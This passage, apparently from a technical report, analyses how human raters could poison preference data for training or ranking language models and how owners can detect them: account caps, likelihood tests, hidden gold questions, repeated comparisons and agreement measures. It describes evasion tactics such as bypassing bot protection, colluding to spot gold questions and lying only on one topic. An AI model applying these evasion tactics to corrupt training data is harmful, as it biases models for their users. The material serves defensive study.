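The design of the evaluation may matter more than limits on each person's submissions. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top model on Chatbot Arena by removing two well-chosen votes out of 57,477. On MT-bench, which uses 80 fixed questions and expert raters, they had to remove 92 out of 3,355, or 2.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to the carefully designed questions and expert raters, though they didn't test either separately.

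### What login, rate limits and bot protection add

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs and $m$ is the number each account may take, so the attacker needs $\lceil N/m \rceil$ accounts, which is $N/m$ rounded up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action and the one-time cost of a tool that recognises the chosen model's answers. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the tool, which Huang and colleagues put at 440 dollars.

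Requiring users to log in with an email address or phone number makes an attack more expensive, because the attacker has to obtain many of them, while most honest users already have one. But a login adds little unless the site also limits what each account can do. Suppose moving a model from second to first place takes 45,000 interactions, each account is limited to 100 in total, and accounts cost $5 each. The attacker then needs 450 accounts, which cost $2,250. If the limit is instead 100 per day, 15 accounts could make all 45,000 interactions in 30 days for $75, so a lifetime cap is much stronger than a daily one.

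Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how ordinary users behave, for instance by setting it at the median number of queries. That would be harsh, since about half of honest users want to make more queries than that.

Bot protection makes each action harder to automate. Arena uses Cloudflare's bot detection and Google's reCAPTCHA, but Zhao and colleagues got past both in October 2024, when they ran 100 automated queries and submitted votes. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. These tools stop the simplest automation but not a determined programmer, and they don't stop people who are paid to vote by hand.

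Rejecting repeated prompts could make an attack much more expensive, because the attacker would have to prepare the recognition tool for each new prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would add about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 over 45,000 interactions. Rejecting repeats would not help if the model's answers are easy to recognise whatever the prompt.

In this cost model, $c_{\text{action}}$ may be negative for paid labelling, because contractors earn money for every label, while Arena's voters work for free. Those earnings may offset part of the attack's cost. Caps and identity checks therefore matter more in a paid project, where making each task slightly more tedious mainly burdens honest workers.

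### A statistical test for dishonest voters

Limits on accounts don't show whether a particular voter is behaving strangely. Chiang and colleagues built an early test for Chatbot Arena that compares each vote with past votes on the same two models and adds up the evidence over a user's first 100 votes. They tried it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 anomalous users, a true positive rate of 52%, and one of the ordinary users. The paper gives the true positive rate as 90%, but that figure better fits the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14).

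Even a false-positive rate of one in 25 can do a lot of harm when most people are honest. Among 10,000 users, 500 of them anomalous, the same rates would mean flagging 260 anomalous users and 380 honest ones. These rates come from only 25 people in each group, so the true rates could be quite different.

Huang and colleagues use a likelihood test, which asks how probable a voter's whole record would be if the voter were honest. The site first estimates from past votes how often honest users make each choice. If $x_i$ is the voter's $i$-th choice, the test computes

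$$T = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

An unusual choice has a low probability, so it adds a lot to $T$. To check whether $T$ is suspiciously large, the site simulates many honest voters facing the same comparisons and counts how many score at least as high. Huang and colleagues flag a voter if fewer than 1% of them do.

Suppose 80% of honest users favour one side in each of 20 comparisons. A typical honest voter takes the minority side four times and scores 20.0. A voter who takes it 10 times scores 36.7. Only about three in 1,000 honest voters would score that high, so the test flags this voter.

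The test is much weaker against a targeted attack. If the storage company's rater judges 500 comparisons and lies only on the five about backups, the test flags her about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for an honest rater. It is more likely to flag an honest person with unusual tastes than to flag her.

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever they had no stake in the result. Min and colleagues confirmed that it detects some forms of rigging, but an attacker who casts enough ordinary-looking votes can avoid most detection and keep most of the benefit.

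Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly altered scores. Anyone who copies the public ranking to look normal then also copies its errors, so the site can test whether a voter's record fits the altered scores better than the true ones. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate. An easier option for the owner of a private dataset is not to show raters how others voted.

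Min and colleagues also tested two simpler defences. The first suspended voters who gave the same non-committal response many times in a row. It removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the chosen model was absent, but it has no effect on an attacker who varies those responses. The second discarded any vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past results, was below 30%. The researchers' best attacks still gained six or seven places under this rule, compared with about ten under its loosest version. When the favourite wins 71% of the time, the rule discards all honest votes for the underdog, or 29% of the honest votes on that pair.

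The likelihood test is harder to use on a preference dataset than on Arena. Arena collects many votes on the same pair of models, so it can estimate how honest people usually vote. In a preference dataset, the two answers are often new, so the owner has to estimate how likely an honest rater is to prefer each one. That estimate has to come from other raters' labels on the same comparison or from a reward model, and the attacker may have influenced both.

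### The cost to honest raters

Identity checks take away anonymity, and Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they have to identify themselves. Someone may not want to ask about an illness or a political opinion from an account tied to their phone number, and the dataset then loses the prompts on which a model most needs guidance. *AVeCQ*'s certificates partly solve this by separating the identity check from the work, although the content of a prompt can still reveal who wrote it.

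Some people will leave rather than comply with checks. Zhao and colleagues see this as the central difficulty for open platforms, which attract users by being free and easy to use. Losing honest raters also makes an attack stronger. Suppose 10 of 200 accounts are malicious and a new identity check drives away 60 of the 190 honest raters. If all ten attackers pass the check, their share of accounts rises from 5% to 7.1%, and the share of three-person votes in which they hold a majority doubles to about 1.5%. The check would have to stop at least four of the ten attackers to bring their share of accounts below the original 5%.

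The raters who stay may also have different preferences from those who leave. An open site doesn't guarantee representative raters either, since Chiang and colleagues expected theirs to attract mostly hobbyists and researchers. But a closed pool can be narrower. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated generated text very differently from how school teachers did. If an owner admits only people with a passport, a stable address and time for a long screening process, the dataset may be harder to poison but reflect the preferences of fewer kinds of people.

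## Checking raters against questions with known answers

Limits on accounts reduce the damage a dishonest rater can do, but they don't reveal who is dishonest. To find out, the dataset's owner can give raters some comparisons with known answers, called gold questions. If these look like ordinary work, raters can't tell which of their answers will be checked.

### Building and hiding the questions

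The owner might collect several hundred comparisons that resemble the ordinary ones, have experts judge each one independently, and use those on which nearly all the experts agree as gold questions. A few experts can agree by chance. If a comparison is a toss-up, five experts will all pick the same answer 6% of the time, while eight will do so 0.8% of the time.

Finding suitable comparisons by hand is slow. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to find candidates and suggest that experts make the final selection. They measure the model's certainty about a comparison as

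$$c = 2\left|\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat P$ is the probability, according to the model, that a rater prefers the first answer. A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a certainty of 0.46. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded label on over 90% of the comparisons in its most certain tenth. An owner who fears poisoning should use a reward model trained on other data, because one trained on the suspect labels may already have learned the attacker's answers.

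The owner then places the gold questions at random positions in each rater's queue and keeps the answers where neither the raters nor the labelling vendor can read them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or about 22 for someone who judges 500 comparisons. The owner compares the number of errors each rater makes with the number honest raters usually make, and retires any question that many people have seen.

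### Expert reviews and trusted test sets

Experts can also review a random sample of the labels that raters have already submitted. The sample can include ordinary comparisons, even arguable ones, and nobody can leak it in advance because the owner draws it after the work is finished. But each review takes expert time and tests only one label, whereas a single gold question can test dozens of raters. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues say that quality control relies mainly on expert checks, but argue that these work poorly for preferences because raters legitimately differ. They propose checking whether each rater's own labels are consistent instead.

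Expert reviews are more informative when raters explain their choices in writing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asked raters to justify each choice in one or two sentences. An expert may not be able to say that preferring the paid storage service is wrong, but if the rater's reason is "A's instructions don't work", the expert can check it by trying the instructions.

A trusted test set measures the trained reward model rather than any rater. Experts judge the comparisons in it, and the owner keeps them out of the raters' queues and the training data. The test set can reveal the combined effect of all the false labels on a topic, including those from raters who passed every other check. It can't show who submitted them, because training mixes everyone's labels. The owner should not reuse gold questions in the test set, because if they have entered the training data, the model may have learned their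 answers.

### When a preference has no right answer

The obvious objection to gold questions is that preferences often have no true answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) acknowledges this but still lists known-answer tasks among the standard ways to measure a rater's reliability. Whether this rules out gold questions depends on what the dataset's owner wants from the raters.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement from raters who supply evidence about a question. When raters stand in for the designers, the designers can mark an answer wrong. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement, though they banned a few who supplied very poor data. DeepMind asked its raters something much closer to a factual question, which was whether answers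 broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) went further than Anthropic by telling raters to rely solely on their own opinions. In such a project, a gold question about tone or values would penalize raters for following the instructions.

Some comparisons have a correct choice that the dataset's owner can defend. One response may contain a clear factual error, such as claiming that nobody can copy photos from a phone to a computer, or it may plainly break a written rule that raters have agreed to apply. In other cases, nearly all of a varied group of experts may prefer the same response. These cases are the most open to dispute, especially if the experts share a background that the raters don't.

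*HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a model that scores images by how much people are likely to prefer them, tested raters on pairs of images drawn from a set of 600 that 20 professional artists had judged. The artists agreed 80% of the time, and a rater had to match their answers on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs before starting work. If this means a typical artist matches each recorded answer 80% of the time, about 37% of such artists would fail the test. Using only pairs on which nearly all the artists agreed would solve much of this problem. If competent raters matched each of those answers 95% of the time, only 0.3% of them would fail.

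HPSv3's developers gave raters an entry test but held them to no fixed standard afterward, because they considered preferences subjective. They relied instead on 9 to 19 opinions per pair. An entry test catches incompetent raters, but an attacker can pass it by answering honestly and begin sabotage once the real work starts.

Agreement among raters is weaker evidence of a correct answer on questions of value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer such questions without a settled opinion. In their study, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A dataset owner who used the original majority verdict as the gold answer on those prompts would have marked some raters wrong for agreeing with the filtered majority.

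If gold questions cover only clear cases, they don't check how raters judge close calls, such as the original comparison about backing up photos. The storage company's rater can get a perfect score on the gold questions by rejecting answers with obvious errors, and still choose the paid service whenever the choice is arguable.

### How many answers to check

When two responses are close in quality, the owner has to compare raters with experts and allow for honest disagreement. Suppose honest raters disagree with experts on 25% of these comparisons. If a dishonest rater reverses her honest choice on 4% of them, she disagrees with experts on 75% of the reversed ones, and her overall disagreement rate is 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 75% = 27%.

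The owner wants a test that flags an honest rater at most 5% of the time and catches this attacker 80% of the time. Writing $p_0$ for the honest disagreement rate and $p_1$ for the attacker's, the number of labels to check is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. With rates of 25% and 27%, the owner needs about 2,950 labels. The example rater judges only 500 comparisons, so the owner could check all of them and still not reliably tell the two rates apart. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the median rater supplied 67 comparisons.

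| What the attacker does | Her disagreement with experts on the checked labels | Labels to check per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Lies on 1% of her work, owner checks at random | 25.5% | 46,600 |
| Lies on 4% of her work, owner checks at random | 27% | 2,950 |
| Lies on 20% of her work, owner checks at random | 35% | 124 |
| Lies on every comparison in one topic, owner checks that topic | 75% | 6 |

For the last row, the owner checks six labels on the topic and raises an alarm if the rater disagrees with the experts on at least four. An honest rater triggers the alarm 3.8% of the time and the attacker 83% of the time. These rates assume that the expert answers are as reliable on this topic as on others and that the rater's errors are independent.

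An owner should therefore stratify the audit by setting a number of checks for each sensitive topic instead of sampling everything evenly. Random assignment gives each rater only about five comparisons on backups, so the owner has to add some. If the questions are unambiguous, the owner needs even fewer checks. Suppose honest raters get only 5% of them wrong and the attacker always lies. Flagging anyone who misses at least two of three questions then catches the attacker 99% of the time and flags 0.7% of honest raters. The attacker can defeat this shorter test by telling the truth whenever the answer is obvious.

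The questions also have to give the attacker a reason to lie. If neither answer mentions the storage service, a rater working for the company has nothing to gain by lying and will probably answer honestly. The owner can include answers that recommend different companies, but the answer with the recommendation should be better in some questions and worse in others. If it were always worse, honest raters might learn to reject anything that resembles an advertisement.

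### Testing 200 raters at once

As with the early test for Chatbot Arena's voters, most of the people flagged can be honest even when the false-positive rate is low. If 194 of the 200 raters are honest, the six-label test flags about seven of them and five of the storage company's six raters.

The simplest correction (named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni) divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of flagging even one honest rater below 5% across 200 tests, each test may flag an honest rater with a probability of at most 0.05 / 200 = 0.025%. Demanding six mistakes out of six just meets this standard but misses most attackers. The alternatives need more answers:

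| Test on the sensitive topic | Honest raters flagged, out of 194 | Attackers caught, out of 6 | Extra answers from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 questions, alarm at 4 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 1,200 |
| 6 questions, alarm at 6 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1,200 |
| 18 questions, alarm at 12 | 0.04 | 5.2 | 3,600 |
| 6 questions with an alarm at 4, then 12 new ones with an alarm at 8 | 0.02 | 4.2 | about 1,350 |

Testing in two stages takes far fewer questions, since only about a dozen raters need the additional ones. The owner has to use new questions in the second stage, because a rater who was unlucky on the first six would carry those mistakes into a combined score.

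Every extra topic adds questions and chances for a false alarm. With ten topics and 200 raters, the owner runs 2,000 tests. Asking 22 questions per topic and setting the alarm at 15 would meet the stricter standard and catch 84% of attackers, but it would require 44,000 answers, nearly half the size of the dataset of 100,000.

An owner can look for poisoned topics first and dishonest raters afterwards. In the scenario where raters write their own prompts, the storage company's six accounts supply 24% of the labels on backups. If they always lie, disagreement with experts on that topic rises from 25% to about 37%, and experts need to review only about 90 randomly chosen labels on backups to detect the rise with 80% power. If the owner assigns prompts at random, the six accounts supply only 3% of the labels on backups, and detecting the resulting rise in disagreement would take more reviews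 than there are labels on the topic.

### Finding reliable raters with a fixed amount of checking

Testing each rater takes more answers as the pool grows. Zhang and colleagues had 3,603 raters, so six questions each would have added about 21,600 answers to their 233,319 comparisons. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove that a dataset's owner does not have to do more checking as the number of raters grows, even if most of them are dishonest.

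The raters give each item, such as an answer, a quality score between 0 and 1. The owner wants to select the best share $\beta$ of the items. At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning their scores match the owner's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters can lie, collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The owner doesn't know which raters are reliable, but assigns items to raters at random and scores some items personally.

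The theorem says that, with at least 99% probability, the owner can select items whose average quality is no more than $\epsilon$ below that of the best possible selection. If there are as many items as raters, this requires a number of ratings of the following order:

$$k_{\text{rater}} \sim \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_{\text{owner}} \sim \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

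Neither formula contains the number of raters. The ratings form a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and most cells are empty. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so their rows would look alike if the grid were full. The algorithm fills in the grid while limiting how many different patterns the rows can contain. If at least 20% of the raters are reliable, they form a group of at least that size, and at most five separate groups can be that large, whether the pool has 200 raters or 200,000. The owner then scores a random sample of items to find out which group to trust, and the precision depends on the size of the sample, as in an opinion poll.

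The owner's scores are essential when reliable raters are a minority. Dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, except that they would give the good scores to the wrong items. Both groups would be equally consistent, so the owner could not tell from the ratings alone which was honest.

Even a fixed amount of work can be far too much. One step of the proof uses a constant of 3 × 8² = 192. Suppose half the raters are reliable, the owner wants the best half of the items, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the step may fail 1% of the time. The owner then needs 192 × ln(400) / (0.5 × 0.1²), or about 230,000 ratings, which is more than twice the size of the example dataset. That many ratings are enough for the proof, but a real dataset might need far fewer. The theoretical minimum for these values is on the order of 200 ratings, multiplied by another constant that is not specified.

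The raters' workload is worse. Ignoring its constant factor, the formula requires 160,000 ratings per rater, and 500 times as many if there are 500 items for every rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say this part of their result can probably be improved.

They also prove a version in which reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the owner, provided they rank items in roughly the same order. This version has a weaker guarantee. If items are simply good or bad and reliable raters judge them correctly 60% of the time, the possible loss of quality rises from $\epsilon$ to $6\epsilon$. Restoring the original guarantee would multiply the owner's work by about 36 and each rater's by 1,296.

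The theorem is also a poor fit for the storage company. It limits only the average loss over all selected items. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and backups make up 1% of the selection, every item about backups could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The theorem concerns scores for single items rather than comparisons, and raters count as unreliable if their honest taste differs from the owner's. The company can still use the theorem's timing, in which the owner scores items after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to those scores.

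### Leaked and repeated gold questions

Gold questions drawn from a small set recur, and the repetition can reveal that they are tests. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that a colluding group can exploit the limited size of a gold set to identify the test questions.

Suppose the owner has 100 gold questions and gives 20 of them to each of the 200 raters. If only one rater judges each ordinary comparison, any comparison that appears in two raters' queues must be a gold question. The storage company could compare the queues of its six accounts and identify about 13 of the 20 gold questions in each. With 1,000 gold questions, it could identify only about two in each queue. But if eight experts each spend four minutes on every gold question, the larger set takes about 530 hours of expert work instead of 53.

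Giving each ordinary comparison to three raters makes gold questions somewhat harder to identify. Each of the six accounts would then share about 75 ordinary comparisons with at least one of the others, so seeing a comparison on more than one account would no longer prove that it was a gold question. The owner can also give different raters different gold questions and stop using a question after a set number of appearances.

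A labelling vendor can pass these checks more easily, because it can read the answers if the owner uploads them to its platform. Outsiders could read Google manuals in Scale AI's public documents, which suggests that answers stored with a vendor could also leak. The vendor has less to leak if the owner inserts the questions and scores the results independently.

### Raters who recognise a check

Some checks are easy to recognise even without a leak. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge posts about well-being, included three attention checks in each bundle of 30 posts. Each check told participants which label to select, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. This catches people who aren't reading, but a saboteur can pass by following the instruction.

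Liu and colleagues compared such instructions with hidden gold questions in an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Ninety people each chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were checks, and received a bonus if they got both checks right. For half the participants, the checks were hidden gold questions. The others saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction telling them which answer to pick.

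| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons, after passing both checks | After failing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap in accuracy between raters who passed and those who failed was 11.1 percentage points with hidden questions and 7.0 with instructions. This fits the theory that hidden questions are more informative, but the evidence is weak. Each rater answered only seven other comparisons, so one mistake lowered their accuracy by about 14 points. The researchers also chose those seven for their fairly clear answers, and nobody in the experiment had a reason to promote a particular result.

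An attacker may recognise even well-hidden test questions because their answers are so clear. The two in this experiment had a predicted preference above 99.99%, which requires a score difference of more than 9. An attacker can run a public reward model on her own queue and answer honestly whenever it predicts a very strong preference. If that covers a tenth of the comparisons, she can still lie on the rest. Including some test questions with less clear answers makes this harder, but more honest raters will be wrongly flagged.

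A rater who knows the pass mark can also decide how much lying is safe. Suppose honest raters miss 5% of gold questions and the owner allows four mistakes in 20. Honest raters pass 99.7% of the time, but someone who lies on a tenth of all comparisons still passes 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues analyse a similar problem with lazy raters, who reduce their effort until they expect to barely pass. Their theory implies that adding gold questions reduces uncertainty about the outcome much more slowly than an ordinary statistical test would suggest. They recommend a few tens to a hundred questions.

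### Expert mistakes and unaudited topics

Wrong answers in the gold set make honest raters more likely to fail. Suppose the experts got 5% of the answers wrong in the same 20-question test. An honest rater would then appear to make mistakes 9.5% of the time, and the chance of failing would rise from 0.3% to 3.6%. In a pool of 194 honest raters, about seven would fail unfairly in each audit, instead of one every two audits.

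The owner should probably recheck a gold question that many otherwise reliable raters miss. But the owner should ask new experts to decide rather than adopt the raters' answer, since colluding accounts might be trying to get the question removed.

Attacks on topics the owner never considered are the hardest to catch with gold questions. If the owner has written questions about politics, medicine and large technology companies, a rater paid to promote a storage service can pass them all by answering honestly. Random expert reviews offer little protection. If she lies on five of her 500 labels, all about backups, and experts check 50 labels at random, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the lies. Even then, it would add only one disagreement to the dozen or so that experts would expect to have with an honest rater.

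*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends reporting how researchers chose their gold questions, how often these appeared and what score raters needed to pass. Someone judging whether a preference dataset is safe from targeted attacks would also need to know which topics the questions covered. The dataset's owner can publish these details once collection has ended and the questions are no longer in use.

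## Measuring whether raters agree with themselves and with each other

Even when a comparison has no known correct answer, the dataset's owner can check a rater by showing it to her twice or by comparing her judgement with other raters' judgements of the same pair. Both checks can cover every topic in the dataset, including ones the owner never expected an attacker to target.

### Showing the same comparison twice

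Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgement when she sees the same comparison again. Suppose a careful rater picks answer A with probability $p$ each time. Her two judgements match if she picks A twice or B twice:

$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a rater picks one of two answers with probability $p = 0.8$ each time she sees the pair, she agrees with her earlier choice 68% of the time. A rater who picks at random agrees with herself 50% of the time, and one who always picks the same answer does so every time.

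A low score can therefore reveal carelessness, but a high score isn't evidence that a rater is honest. The storage company's rater can get a perfect score on comparisons about backups because she follows a fixed rule, while a careful rater who finds the choice difficult gets 68%. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer also gets a perfect score, unless the owner swaps the two answers the second time. She then contradicts herself on every repeat. Swapping doesn't affect the storage company's rater, because she looks for the company's name.

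Real raters may be no more consistent than the careful rater in this example. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use stored information about people, ten participants judged pairs of answers to their own past questions. Three days later, they judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
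|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is small, so the margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 percentage points, and the gap between "slightly" and "much" could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may not be full reversals. Still, it seems unwise to assume that an attentive person will nearly always repeat a preference.

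The researchers responded by using only the "much better" judgements to train and test their model, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons where participants had preferred one answer. An owner who did this to a whole dataset would discard more than half of the honest preferences, while attackers could keep all their false labels in the dataset by marking them "much better".

### Experts or repeats

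In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues contrast repeated comparisons with expert checks. They model a low-effort rater as one who pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. The dataset's owner wants to distinguish raters who meet a target, such as 95% attention, from those below a penalty threshold, such as 80%.

For expert checks, they calculate a minimum for the chance of failing a good rater plus the chance of passing a bad one:

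$$\text{total error} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-nD}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels checked, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two raters' labels look. No test can do better, even one that uses the exact probability that people prefer each answer.

$D$ is small when most comparisons are close calls. Suppose attentive people choose the more popular answer 73% of the time, as in the example about phone photos. An expert then has to check at least 310 labels to tell a fully attentive rater from one who decides a fifth of her labels by coin toss, with a total error of 10%. If attentive people choose the more popular answer 95% of the time, the minimum is 28.

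Liu and colleagues did this calculation for four real datasets. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), experts would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and experts must check several hundred of them, the company might as well pay the experts to do the rating.

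For repeated comparisons, the model predicts that a rater's two answers will match with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The new quantity, $\delta$, describes how unstable an attentive rater's judgements are. If $\delta$ is 0, she always gives the same answer when asked again, and if it is 1, her second answer is unrelated to her first. The formula doesn't depend on what other people prefer, so it doesn't penalize an honest rater for having unusual tastes.

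In Liu and colleagues' simulations, repeats had lower error than the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. The researchers generated the matches from the formula above instead of having people relabel anything, so the result depends on $\delta$ being small. They calculated the effects of different pay schemes with a $\delta$ of 0.02 and tried values up to 0.20. Attentive raters match themselves 99% of the time at 0.02 and 90% of the time at 0.20. The 68% in the three-day study would correspond to a $\delta$ of 0.64 if all ten participants were paying attention.

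This greatly changes the number of repeats needed. The next table again assumes a rater who answers at random on a fifth of her work, an 80% chance of catching her, and a 5% chance of flagging a careful rater.

| $\delta$ | Careful rater matches herself | Partly careless rater matches herself | Repeats needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 89% | about 27 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 82% | about 105 |
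| 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,060 |

In the last case, the owner would need twice as many repeats as the 500 comparisons each rater judges in the example dataset. Even catching a rater who answers every comparison at random would take about 44 repeats. The owner can reduce this to about eight by repeating only clear comparisons, on which careful raters give the same answer 90% of the time. Enough clear comparisons may be hard to find, since even the "much better" judgements in the three-day study held up only 74% of the time.

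### Paying raters for consistency

The owner can also tie pay to these checks. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus, which a rater receives only if enough of her answers match, with linear pay, which rises with every match. They measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how much effort a rater makes.

With $n$ checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for a bonus and $1/n$ for linear pay. Going from 20 to 80 checks therefore cuts it to 41% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. A bonus does worse because a careful rater can lose all of it through a few unlucky mismatches, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that possibility. Liu and colleagues show that bonuses are not the best scheme when effort can take any value, and that no scheme improves faster than linear pay as the number of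 checks grows. Earlier work had found bonuses to be best when workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

Both schemes assume that an inattentive rater answers at random. But a rater paid for consistency could choose the longer answer every time, which takes no thought and earns a perfect score and full payment even if the owner swaps the answers. A saboteur who follows a fixed rule would also be paid in full. Paying for consistency therefore only makes sense alongside a check on the criteria raters are using.

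### Four kinds of consistency

A mismatch need not mean carelessness if the rater never had a settled opinion. To tell the possible causes apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four measures:

| Type of consistency | What the owner changes | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time of the question | The rater has no stable preference. |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | The rater makes up an opinion from details of the wording. |
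| Order | Which answer comes first | The rater is cutting corners or favours a position. |
| Cross-item | The question, but not the value it concerns | The rater has no coherent position on that value. |

Each of the first three measures is the share of repeated items on which the two judgements match. The last is the correlation between a rater's judgements on related questions. The storage company's rater would score well on all four because she favours the same company in every comparison about backups.

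To see how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. People rated chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. Both datasets use scores out of 100 instead of pairwise choices, and a pair counted as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the main text but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in an appendix, both at the same similarity threshold. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which fits the appendix better.

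Some individual cases are hard to explain as a change of taste. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and a score of 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points.

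Removing inconsistent raters would also change which opinions the dataset contains. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. In simulated panels of five, the majority's verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent raters may not have been better judges. The researchers measured consistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's scores overall, so someone who carefully distinguished mild privacy problems from serious ones could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters improves the trained model.

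As a basic check, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In the example dataset, that means 25 to 40 repeats for each of the 200 raters, or 5,000 to 8,000 extra labels in total. With 25 repeats, a careful rater who truly agrees with themselves 68% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 86%. Excluding everyone who scored below 60% would remove about 28 of the 194 honest raters but, on average, fewer than one of the storage company's six.

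### Agreement with other people

Comparing raters with each other catches some saboteurs whom repeated questions miss. The next table assumes that, on every comparison, careful raters choose the more popular answer 80% of the time.

| Type of rater | Matches her own earlier answer | Matches another careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, sometimes changes her mind | 68% | 68% |
| Careful, never changes her mind | 100% | 68% |
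| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses every honest judgement | 68% | 32% |
| Always picks the less popular answer on backups (1% of her work), honest elsewhere | 68.3% | 67.5% |

A rater who reverses every preference label is exactly as self-consistent as an honest rater, but she stands out when her labels are compared with other raters' labels. A targeted attacker doesn't stand out in either self-consistency or agreement with other raters.

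Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each choose the first answer on 90 of 100 comparisons. Even if they choose at random, they will agree on about 82 of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The two raters above have a kappa of 0 if they agree on 82 comparisons. If each had chosen the first answer half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 82 agreements would give a kappa of 0.64.

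When the owner randomises which answer comes first, chance agreement is usually close to 50%. The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' raters would then give a kappa of about 0.45. Kappa can be negative. For example, the rater who reverses everything has a kappa of −0.36 with a careful rater.

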